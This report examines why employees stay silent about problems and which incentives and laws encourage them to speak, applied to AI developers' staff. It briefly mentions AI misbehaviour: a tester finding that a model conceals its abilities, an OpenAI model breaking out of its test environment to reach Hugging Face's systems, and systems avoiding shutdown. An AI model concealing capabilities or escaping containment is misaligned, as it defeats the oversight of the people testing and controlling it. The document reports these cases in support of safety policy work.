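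Dotan and colleagues hope their model will help companies put AI ethics principles into practice, which few had done. It turns the framework's recommendations into statements about what a company does. An evaluator then scores how much the company's activities cover, how robust they are and how diverse their contributors are.

This goes further than NIST's documentation questions for Govern 4.1. To judge whether an activity is robust, an evaluator has to ask whether the company carries it out regularly and with enough resources, so a policy that nobody follows should score badly. The model can therefore measure behaviour if the evaluator checks what people do, but it does not measure beliefs. A company may have practices to encourage critical thinking while its engineers think that criticising would ruin their careers.

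A maturity score has to pass the same three tests as a survey. Two evaluators who visit the same company should give it similar scores, and an index such as r_wg could measure their agreement. Companies that manage risk differently should receive different scores, and those with higher scores should later have fewer serious failures. The last test will take years, and companies that assess themselves have an interest in the result.

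The invented developer could do well on such an assessment. It has a reporting channel, managers who usually reply within a month, and three decisions that changed as a result. An evaluator would learn about the seven uneasy testers only by asking for the survey results broken down by team, or by talking to the testers.

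## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

Seven of the invented company's twelve testers did not say they were comfortable raising concerns, and the survey could not show why. Suppose one of them finds that a model due for release next week sometimes gives dangerous instructions. If she reports it, she may immediately annoy her manager and hold up colleagues who have worked on the launch for months. The benefit will go to strangers later, and only if somebody acts on her report.

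Ethan Burris and Jim Detert, two professors who study why employees speak up, call this weighing of benefit against risk "voice calculus", according to Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023). One can write it as an inequality. The tester speaks up if

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that her report leads to a fix, B is how much the fix matters to her, q is the chance that someone makes her suffer for reporting, and C is how badly. Few people calculate like this, and some will report a danger whatever it costs them. But the inequality separates two reasons for silence. A frightened employee sees a large q × C. An employee who thinks reporting is futile sees a p close to zero. Protecting her from reprisals will not help much, because even the half-hour it takes to write the report then seems wasted.

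Staff also see more of the harm than the benefit of speaking up. If a tester reports a fault and managers fix it, nobody can prove that it would have caused an accident, but her whole team may notice if they punish her for reporting it.

### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full-time while studying for a business degree. Thirty-four of them had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. They most often stayed silent about the performance of a colleague or superior, followed by problems with how the organisation worked. One man said his colleagues generally kept quiet when they saw "holes in the research process".

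The 40 interviewees most often said they stayed silent because they feared a negative label, such as troublemaker or complainer, which would damage relationships they valued. This fear is milder than the fear of losing a job, but harder for an employer to remove, because no policy can stop people from privately thinking of a colleague as a complainer. The interviewees were volunteers, and the interviewers asked them for examples of silence, so the study is better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do.

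Surveys suggest that people stay silent because speaking up seems futile at least as often as because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes figures from the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26 per cent of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because they saw no point in speaking, and 20 per cent because they feared the consequences. At one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. Both results cover suggestions for improvement, which are usually safer to offer than bad news, and people may find it less embarrassing to say there was no point than to admit they were scared. The figures therefore do not prove that futility matters more when lives are at stake, but employees would probably still often stay silent if a company removed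 only the fear.

Many employees believe both that speaking up is dangerous and that their manager does not want to know, according to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*. Each belief can strengthen the other, because someone who watches a manager humiliate a colleague learns both. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys summarised by NYU Stern, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who feel they have little power relative to others at work are also more likely to withhold what they know.

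Feeling safe to speak up and believing that it will make a difference may affect conduct differently. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan measured speaking up and holding back separately in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), since the same person can do plenty of both. Psychological safety was more closely linked to how much people held back, while the belief that they could make a difference was more closely linked to how much they spoke up.

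Silence can also come from habit. Detert and Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies how teams learn, found that speaking up often seems risky because it feels out of place, according to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. They identified several unwritten rules, including that employees should not go over the boss's head or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about data is bad for safety work because early warnings rarely come with proof.

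Other people stay silent because they deal with the problem themselves. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals and found that they ran into a problem, such as missing medicine or information, about once an hour. The nurses responded with a quick fix 93 per cent of the time and told somebody who might be able to prevent a recurrence only 7 per cent of the time. They were experienced and dedicated, but they were short of time and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues. Software engineers who patch a fault without recording it also leave their employer unaware of the problem.

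Whether the fear of speaking up is justified depends on the workplace. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* reports that speaking up generally goes with good career outcomes, but in some circumstances leads to lower status and worse performance ratings. But people mostly speak up when they expect a fair hearing, so their outcomes may not show what would happen if those who kept quiet spoke up too. In a Belgian study of 138 pairs of colleagues, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, employees who offered their supervisor more constructive resistance, as rated by a co-worker, also reported more rudeness, ridicule or other abuse from that supervisor. The supervisors may have been retaliating, or the employees may have been resisting because they had bad supervisors.

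### The wards that seemed to make more mistakes

Research on psychological safety owes much to an unexpected result in Edmondson's (1996) *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Edmondson set out to show that well-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about leadership and teamwork in their unit.

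Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, which counts against the possibility that good managers simply had sicker patients, who need more drugs.

Her explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors that came to light. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and its nurses reveal 18, while another makes 40 and its nurses reveal 8. The first ward makes half as many errors but has more than twice as many on record. If good managers make nurses more willing to report errors, their wards will look worse.

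Some of her evidence supports this explanation well. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody had volunteered them, but only 0.31 for errors investigators also found in the charts, which could easily be chance. A second researcher, who had not seen the survey or the error rates, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who said that after an error "I was made to feel like a two-year-old".

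Edmondson's study of hospital units is weaker evidence because it covered only eight, so one unusual ward could change the result. The survey's measure of willingness to report errors correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so it is unclear whether the open units were safer. Even so, a hospital that rewarded low error counts might have rewarded the wards where nurses were afraid to report errors.

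A later study separated two influences on how many errors teams report. Hannes Leroy and colleagues surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and examined their error reports six months later, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*. Teams with more psychological safety reported more errors, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. Teams tended to score higher on both when their head nurses' actions on safety matched their words. A team could therefore improve in both respects and still report the same number of errors.

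### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety, a term she did not use in the hospital study, as a team's shared belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". She developed a questionnaire to measure it and gave it to teams at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 people in 51 teams responded.

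The scale has seven statements. One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", where disagreement is the favourable answer. Others are "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and "It is safe to take a risk on this team". All seven concern the respondent's own team. None mentions senior managers or whether anyone acts on the problems members raise, so a team could score highly even if its members believed the company would ignore those problems.

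Differences between teams accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers, a much higher share than in most of the clinic questionnaires discussed earlier. This supports treating psychological safety as a property of teams. Teams can differ widely even under the same employer. Three publications teams with similar resources and tasks averaged 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A member of the lowest-scoring team said that its leader did not want to hear when things went badly, according to a summary of Edmondson's work.

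Edmondson found that teams that felt safer also learned more. She measured learning by whether teams sought feedback, discussed errors and tested assumptions. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the differences in learning when members rated their own team's learning, and 35 per cent when managers outside the team rated it. The second figure is more trustworthy because different people rated safety and learning. Teams with more psychological safety also did better work, according to the people who received it, apparently because they learned more.

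In interviews, workers on a team that stained furniture described thanking colleagues who pointed out drips on a finished part. One member recalled that under an earlier leader, they would have taken revenge by looking for a mistake by that colleague.

Edmondson also tested something close to the difference between fear and futility. She argued that people will reveal an error if they expect no rejection and think the team can make good use of the information. Once she allowed for psychological safety, confidence in the team's ability made no significant difference to learning when members rated their own learning, but it did when outsiders rated it. The study therefore does not settle whether psychological safety is enough. It also measured people's confidence in their own team, which is not the same as confidence that senior managers will act.

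The teams all came from one company, and Edmondson surveyed them once. Psychological safety may lead to learning, but a team that discusses an error without anyone getting hurt will also feel safer afterwards. She thought that both happened and that her data could not show how each affected the other over time. She also could not fully distinguish psychological safety from trust.

### What the later studies found

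The main meta-analysis, by Frazier et al. (2017), pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives some of the correlations with psychological safety.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Speaking up ("voice") | 0.31 | Too few studies |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
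| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Satisfaction | 0.53 | 0.69 |

These figures are higher than the observed correlations because Frazier et al. corrected them for the imprecision of questionnaires. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both had a reliability of 0.77, for example, an observed correlation of 0.48 would become 0.48 ÷ 0.77, or 0.62. The uncorrected correlations from a company's own survey are therefore likely to be lower than those in the table.

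The corrected correlation between psychological safety and speaking up is 0.31, so safety accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in how much people speak up. Surprisingly, this link is weaker than the one between safety and learning. Part of the reason may be that questionnaires on learning ask about discussing errors and disagreements, which overlaps with the safety scale. Another may be that some people who aren't afraid to speak up still see no point in it.

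The link between psychological safety and task performance is less certain. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when someone rated performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure such as sales or output. It was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals received or accepted the stronger results. Frazier et al. did not find such differences for most outcomes, but managers have little evidence that psychological safety raises measurable output.

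Most of these studies are also correlational. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and emphasised that psychological safety and inclusive leaders are important for speaking up. Such surveys cannot rule out that people feel safe because they have already spoken up without harm. Only trials that try to raise psychological safety can show what it causes.

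### When safety is not enough, or does harm

A team can be psychologically safe without always being comfortable, although managers sometimes equate the two. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness. She also distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreement to protect their friendships. An engineer on a psychologically safe team may be very uncomfortable in a meeting where three colleagues criticise her design thoroughly, but she does not expect them to think less of her afterwards.

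Psychological safety without demanding standards may make work worse. *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023), by Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli, found that in routine work the benefits of psychological safety levelled off, and performance declined when it was very high. Holding the team jointly responsible for results reduced the problem. Much AI testing is repetitive, so the finding could apply to people who run the same checks on every version of a system.

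Psychological safety can also help a team misbehave. In a study of 126 student teams, *Thick as Thieves* (Pearsall and Ellis, 2011) found that teams whose members judged actions by their results rather than by rules were more likely to cheat, particularly when psychological safety was high. Proposing to cheat is an interpersonal risk too, and people take it more readily among colleagues who won't report them. A team of AI developers might speak frankly with one another and still agree to skip a test.

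Speaking up does not always prevent an accident, because the listener may ignore the warning or have no power to act. Mark Noort, Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie analysed cockpit recordings from 172 aviation accidents in *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (2021). The crew had voiced concern about safety in all but two. The recordings came only from flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show how many other flights a warning saved.

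In an office, the person who hears a concern often has a boss too. *Sounds of Silence* mentions a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Even if the tester trusts her supervisor completely and reports the dangerous instructions, the supervisor may be too nervous to pass the report on. This is why effective challenge, which NIST borrowed from banking, requires reviewers with the standing to change a decision.

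### What software engineers do about their concerns

Studies of people who build software suggest that a lack of power keeps them silent as much as fear does. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 across five continents. The practitioners' concerns ranged from a single bug to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Many had recognised an ethical problem without help but could not resolve it.

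Some engineers held back because their income or visa depended on their job, which gave them more to lose by objecting. Company incentives also discouraged them. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems is not enough and that they need more power, including collective power, to act on those problems. People with strong concerns may have been more likely to take part, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are. But it suggests that a company could follow much of what NIST recommends under Govern 4.1, including training people to think critically, and still leave them just as unable to change anything.

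Even specialists in responsible AI, whose job is to raise concerns, find it hard to do so. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed such staff at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They found that product teams cared most about launch dates, and that managers rewarded what they could measure, which put ethical improvements at a disadvantage. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the specialists relied on. Those who raised a problem took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Their employers had not given them the authority to do their job, so they had to rely on persuasion and goodwill, and they used up some of that goodwill each time they asked a colleague to delay.

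### What is different about AI developers

Leading AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years, so a tester who reports a problem may have more to lose. An engineer who is still due $1 million of shares and sees a 3 per cent chance of losing her job over a report faces an expected loss of $30,000, excluding her salary. Some exit agreements have also put shares that staff had already earned at risk. Her colleagues hold shares too, so a warning that delays a launch may also cost them money.

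Few companies develop the most advanced systems, and their researchers tend to know one another. A reputation as a troublemaker could therefore follow someone to the only other employers who do the same work. But rare skills give researchers bargaining power that refinery workers did not have. A company desperate to keep a leading researcher may tolerate a lot of criticism from her, though perhaps not from the contractor who tests the model.

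Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a worry is justified. A nurse who questions a dose can consult a textbook or a friend at another hospital, but a tester worried about an unreleased model often cannot describe it to anyone outside the company and may not know what other teams have found. If she believes she needs solid data before speaking up, secrecy may stop her from ever getting enough.

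People in the field also disagree about which risks are real. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

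Nurses may disagree about whether to report a wrong dose, but they agree that it was wrong. When a tester reports that an AI model is concealing its abilities, however, her manager may think the danger is imaginary. Even if he has no wish to punish her, he will not delay the release unless the company decided beforehand which test results would require a delay.

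## Which incentives and protections lead people to raise concerns?

Employers and legislators can encourage a tester to raise concerns by making her report more likely to lead to a fix, reducing the risk that she suffers for making it, or offering a cash reward. Managers who investigate quickly give her reason to think that reporting works. Confidentiality makes it harder to punish her, and immunity or a right to compensation limits the harm if someone tries. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and finance, and several of these measures can distort what people report.

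### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The investigation revealed how little information different parts of the industry shared, and a national reporting programme followed, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA.

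The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975. It enforces the rules pilots must follow and can suspend their certificates, so pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised this and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can report to NASA a hazard or a mistake, including their own. The form has a strip that identifies the reporter, so NASA's staff can contact them with questions. The staff then return the strip with a time stamp, keep no copy, and delete anything in the report that could identify a person. NASA publishes what it learns and tells the FAA about urgent hazards without naming anyone.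 The FAA is not allowed to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, and it states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The FAA may still hear of a mistake from somebody else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot's report to NASA then gives her limited immunity. The FAA can find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets these conditions:

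- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System sends the reporter a stamped strip as proof that she filed a report. NASA warns people not to use the system for crimes and accidents, because it forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. These exclusions stop a reckless pilot from escaping punishment by filing a report.

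The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. These totals show that people are willing to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same fifty years. AOPA's guide notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver of penalties. A hazard is just as real if the pilot reported it out of self-interest, but the reports probably include more mistakes that could lead to a penalty than mistakes that could not.

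A falling number of reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate programme for smaller operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Rule violations fell from six to none over the same months. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, but it warned that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, said this last explanation could be more likely because other reporting channels were as busy as ever.

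An AI developer could not simply copy the scheme. The FAA waives only its own penalties, which does not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot. Staff at an AI company mostly fear their employer, so a regulator's waiver would do little to protect them. Confidential reports to an outside body would be more useful, but removing the reporter's name might not hide her identity, because describing a fault in an unreleased model could point to the few people who had tested it. The outside body might have to combine several reports before publishing anything, which would delay the warning.

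### Do hotlines help?

Many companies run a hotline, a telephone line or website through which staff can report misconduct, often anonymously. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies whose hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This suggests that a rise in reports can be a good sign, though directors may take it as bad news.

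Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a study of data from NAVEX Global, which supplies hotlines to over half of the 500 largest American companies. The researchers counted a hotline as more active if more employees used it, reports contained more information and managers followed up more often. In the 2018 version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would have a busier hotline than about 84 per cent of the others.

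Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems, and that they reflect managers' efforts to deal with problems early. Edmondson's findings on hospital wards are a similar reason for caution about error counts. But unlike experimenters, Stubben and Welch could not choose which companies had active hotlines. Managers who treat staff well may receive more reports and have fewer employees who want to sue, even if the hotline itself has no effect.

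The reports also concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. A company has a strong interest in dealing with these because they cost it money or expose it to legal claims. It may have less to gain from a report that its model could help a stranger commit a crime, particularly if the law does not hold the company responsible. The findings are a good reason not to reward managers when a hotline receives few reports, but they are weaker evidence that a hotline would make an AI system safer.

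A hotline may do harm if nothing happens to the people it exposes. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such systems in a laboratory where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which the researchers consider usual in practice. They also warn that a hotline can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common there. An auditor who confirmed that the hotline existed would then record it as a protection, even though staff had already learned to ignore it.

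A review by IZA World of Labor, which summarises research on employment, finds that staff may stay silent for moral reasons as well as from fear, as some regard reporting a colleague as disloyal. The review recommends that companies consider a wide range of measures. It lists fewer reports to the authorities as an advantage of internal reporting, but this benefits the public only if the company fixes the problem. Otherwise, internal reporting may prevent the problem from reaching someone who would fix it.

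### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people for information about breaches of securities law. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. A penalty of $20 million could bring an employee $2 million to $6 million, enough to make up for a lost career in many occupations.

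When the SEC's whistleblower reward programme began after the 2008 crisis, companies complained that employees would go straight to the SEC and give managers no chance to correct a fault. Iwasaki (2025), a legal scholar, describes the effect of rewards on internal reporting as a new question in countries that have introduced or considered them. In theory, rewards could either discourage or encourage internal reporting. An employee who tells her manager may lose the reward if the company quietly fixes the problem. But a company that knows its staff can go to the SEC has more reason to investigate internal reports well, and staff who see it doing so may be more willing to report internally.

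The SEC rejected the companies' demand that employees report internally first, but tried to reduce the disadvantages of doing so. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as if she had contacted it on the date of her internal report. She can also receive a reward if the company investigates her report and passes the results to the SEC, and taking part in the company's own procedure can increase the amount.

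The SEC has said that a large majority of the employees who won awards had first raised their concern internally. This suggests that rewards do not make everyone bypass their managers. However, the figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem and who never went to the SEC, and it does not show how many employees would have spoken to a manager if there had been no reward. In 2018 the Supreme Court gave employees another reason to report to the SEC. It held that the stronger protection against retaliation in the 2010 law that created the award programme covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

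Rewards that rise with the penalty may also tempt an employee to wait while a fraud grows. The risk that a colleague will report first counteracts this, because the SEC pays for original information.

Rewards of this kind fit AI safety poorly because they are paid out of penalties, and a company may release a dangerous model without breaking any law. An employee could qualify for one if the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but the reward would be for exposing the lie. The proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers offers no reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), though an employee may be able to claim one under a separate law if the company defrauded the government.

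### Bonuses for results and bonuses for silence

Ordinary pay probably affects more people than whistleblower rewards, since every employee has a salary and few will ever find a fraud. Elizabeth Sheedy, who helped develop the bank questionnaire on risk climate, worked with Le Zhang and Kenny Tam to test the effect of pay in *Incentives and Culture in Risk Compliance* (2019). In their experiments, finance professionals complied less with risk policies when their pay varied with profit than when it was fixed. A climate that favoured risk management improved compliance.

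Because these were experiments, the researchers could change the pay and observe the effect, which a survey of existing banks cannot do. But the participants made simulated decisions for a few hours, with much less money at stake than in a real job and no risk to their careers. They also had to follow a rule themselves, whereas someone who raises a concern has to get other people to act. The result still supports what NIST suggests about incentives and gives a reason not to tie safety reviewers' pay to launches.

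Paying staff to have few incidents can discourage them from reporting. Suppose each of ten engineers receives a $5,000 bonus in any quarter when the team records no more than three incidents. Whoever records a fourth costs the team $50,000, and her colleagues will know who did it. If the incident harmed nobody, the team can easily agree that it hardly counts. The company's incident figures then improve while it learns less about its systems. Paying for each report could instead lead staff to file trivial ones.

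Companies can instead delay part of a bonus (deferral) or recover one already paid (clawback). European law generally requires banks to defer at least 40 per cent of the bonus of anyone who takes significant risks for them, usually over four or five years. A manager who knows that a fault could cost him money in three years has more reason to listen when a tester reports it today. But once he has approved a faulty product, he has a reason to hide the fault until his bonus is paid. The company could reduce the penalty for managers who promptly disclose their own mistakes, much as the FAA does for pilots.

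The shares that AI developers give their staff also defer pay, but their value depends on the company's commercial success, so they encourage patience but not necessarily caution. They also give the employer something to take away from staff who criticise it, as OpenAI's staff learned in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

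The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report crimes and other breaches, did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

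- Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned pay because of such criticism.
- To provide an anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- To support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed.

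Only the third resembles what NIST means by a safety-first mindset. The others limit what a company may do to a particular person.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation against employees who report in good faith and confirms that they may go to government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Both policies leave employees freer to speak than OpenAI did months earlier, when it asked for silence. Neither grants the signatories' most controversial request, which was to protect employees who publish confidential information because the company has ignored their concerns.

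These policies are the sort of protection NIST suggests under Govern 4.1. But the company writes the policy, decides whether an employee acted in good faith, investigates its own managers and can change the wording later. An employee who believes the company broke its promise may struggle to enforce it, since American employers often state that their policies are not contracts. OpenAI changed course in 2024 without a court order, because the dispute became public and the company needed to keep its researchers. A less prominent employee at a lesser-known company could not count on the same pressure.

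A recent case shows why it matters who decides whether a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but the public facts do not establish why she lost her job. Under a company policy, the company decides that question itself, whereas a statute allows a court to make both sides produce their emails and witnesses.

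### What the law covers

No federal statute specifically protects American private-sector staff who warn about dangerous AI. Existing laws tend to cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

California went further in September 2025, when it enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. In the U.S. Senate, Republican Chuck Grassley introduced a bill called the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties.

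| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
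| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act |
| Remedies | Include court orders against the employer and legal fees | Vary by country and include compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

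Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues offer a test case from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might struggle to show that a break-in at one company could cause harm on that scale, though she could argue that a model able to escape its restrictions might do worse next time. Under the federal bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The law for federal employees uses the same standard, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

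SB 53 does more for people who want to report internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must tell all staff, including remote workers, about their rights. The official digest published by CalMatters confirms that large frontier developers, the biggest companies the law covers, must provide an anonymous reporting process. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to their officers and directors. Monthly updates address the fear that a report will be ignored, which protection against dismissal does not.

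SB 53 gives no new protection to many of the people who might notice a problem. An engineer who works on the product, or a contractor who tests it, may see the same fault as a safety specialist but not hold a job that qualifies for the new protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of law, but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the notices but thinks the protections fall short.

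In Europe, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such providers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while they write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office should tell them what it has done within three months, or within six in exceptional cases. It gained more power to act on their reports when enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

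The European protection may cover reports that a company failed to deal with a known danger, although it depends on a breach of law and so sounds narrower than the American bill. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so such a failure may itself be a breach. Location is a bigger limit for staff in San Francisco. They may be able to send a report to Brussels, but a European court may not be able to get them their jobs back.

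### The federal bill and its gaps

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company would then lose unless it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule matters because managers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining.

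Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, no contract could remove these rights, and no employer could force a dispute over them into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. The bill would also partly address OpenAI's exit agreements. Kokotajlo could have spoken to Congress regardless of what he had signed. But the bill would not have protected him for speaking to journalists or signing an open letter, because it does not list the press or the public as recipients. It also does not mention shares, though a court could perhaps restore them under its power to order "any other appropriate remedy".

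The bill may also define a concern too narrowly. It refers to a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so an employer might argue that it doesn't protect a tester who reports a fault on the day she finds it, because she has not yet seen anyone fail to respond. Congress could avoid this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, judge that the bill already meets most requirements for a strong law, but propose changes to the concerns and people it covers, the penalties, the remedies and the reporting channels.

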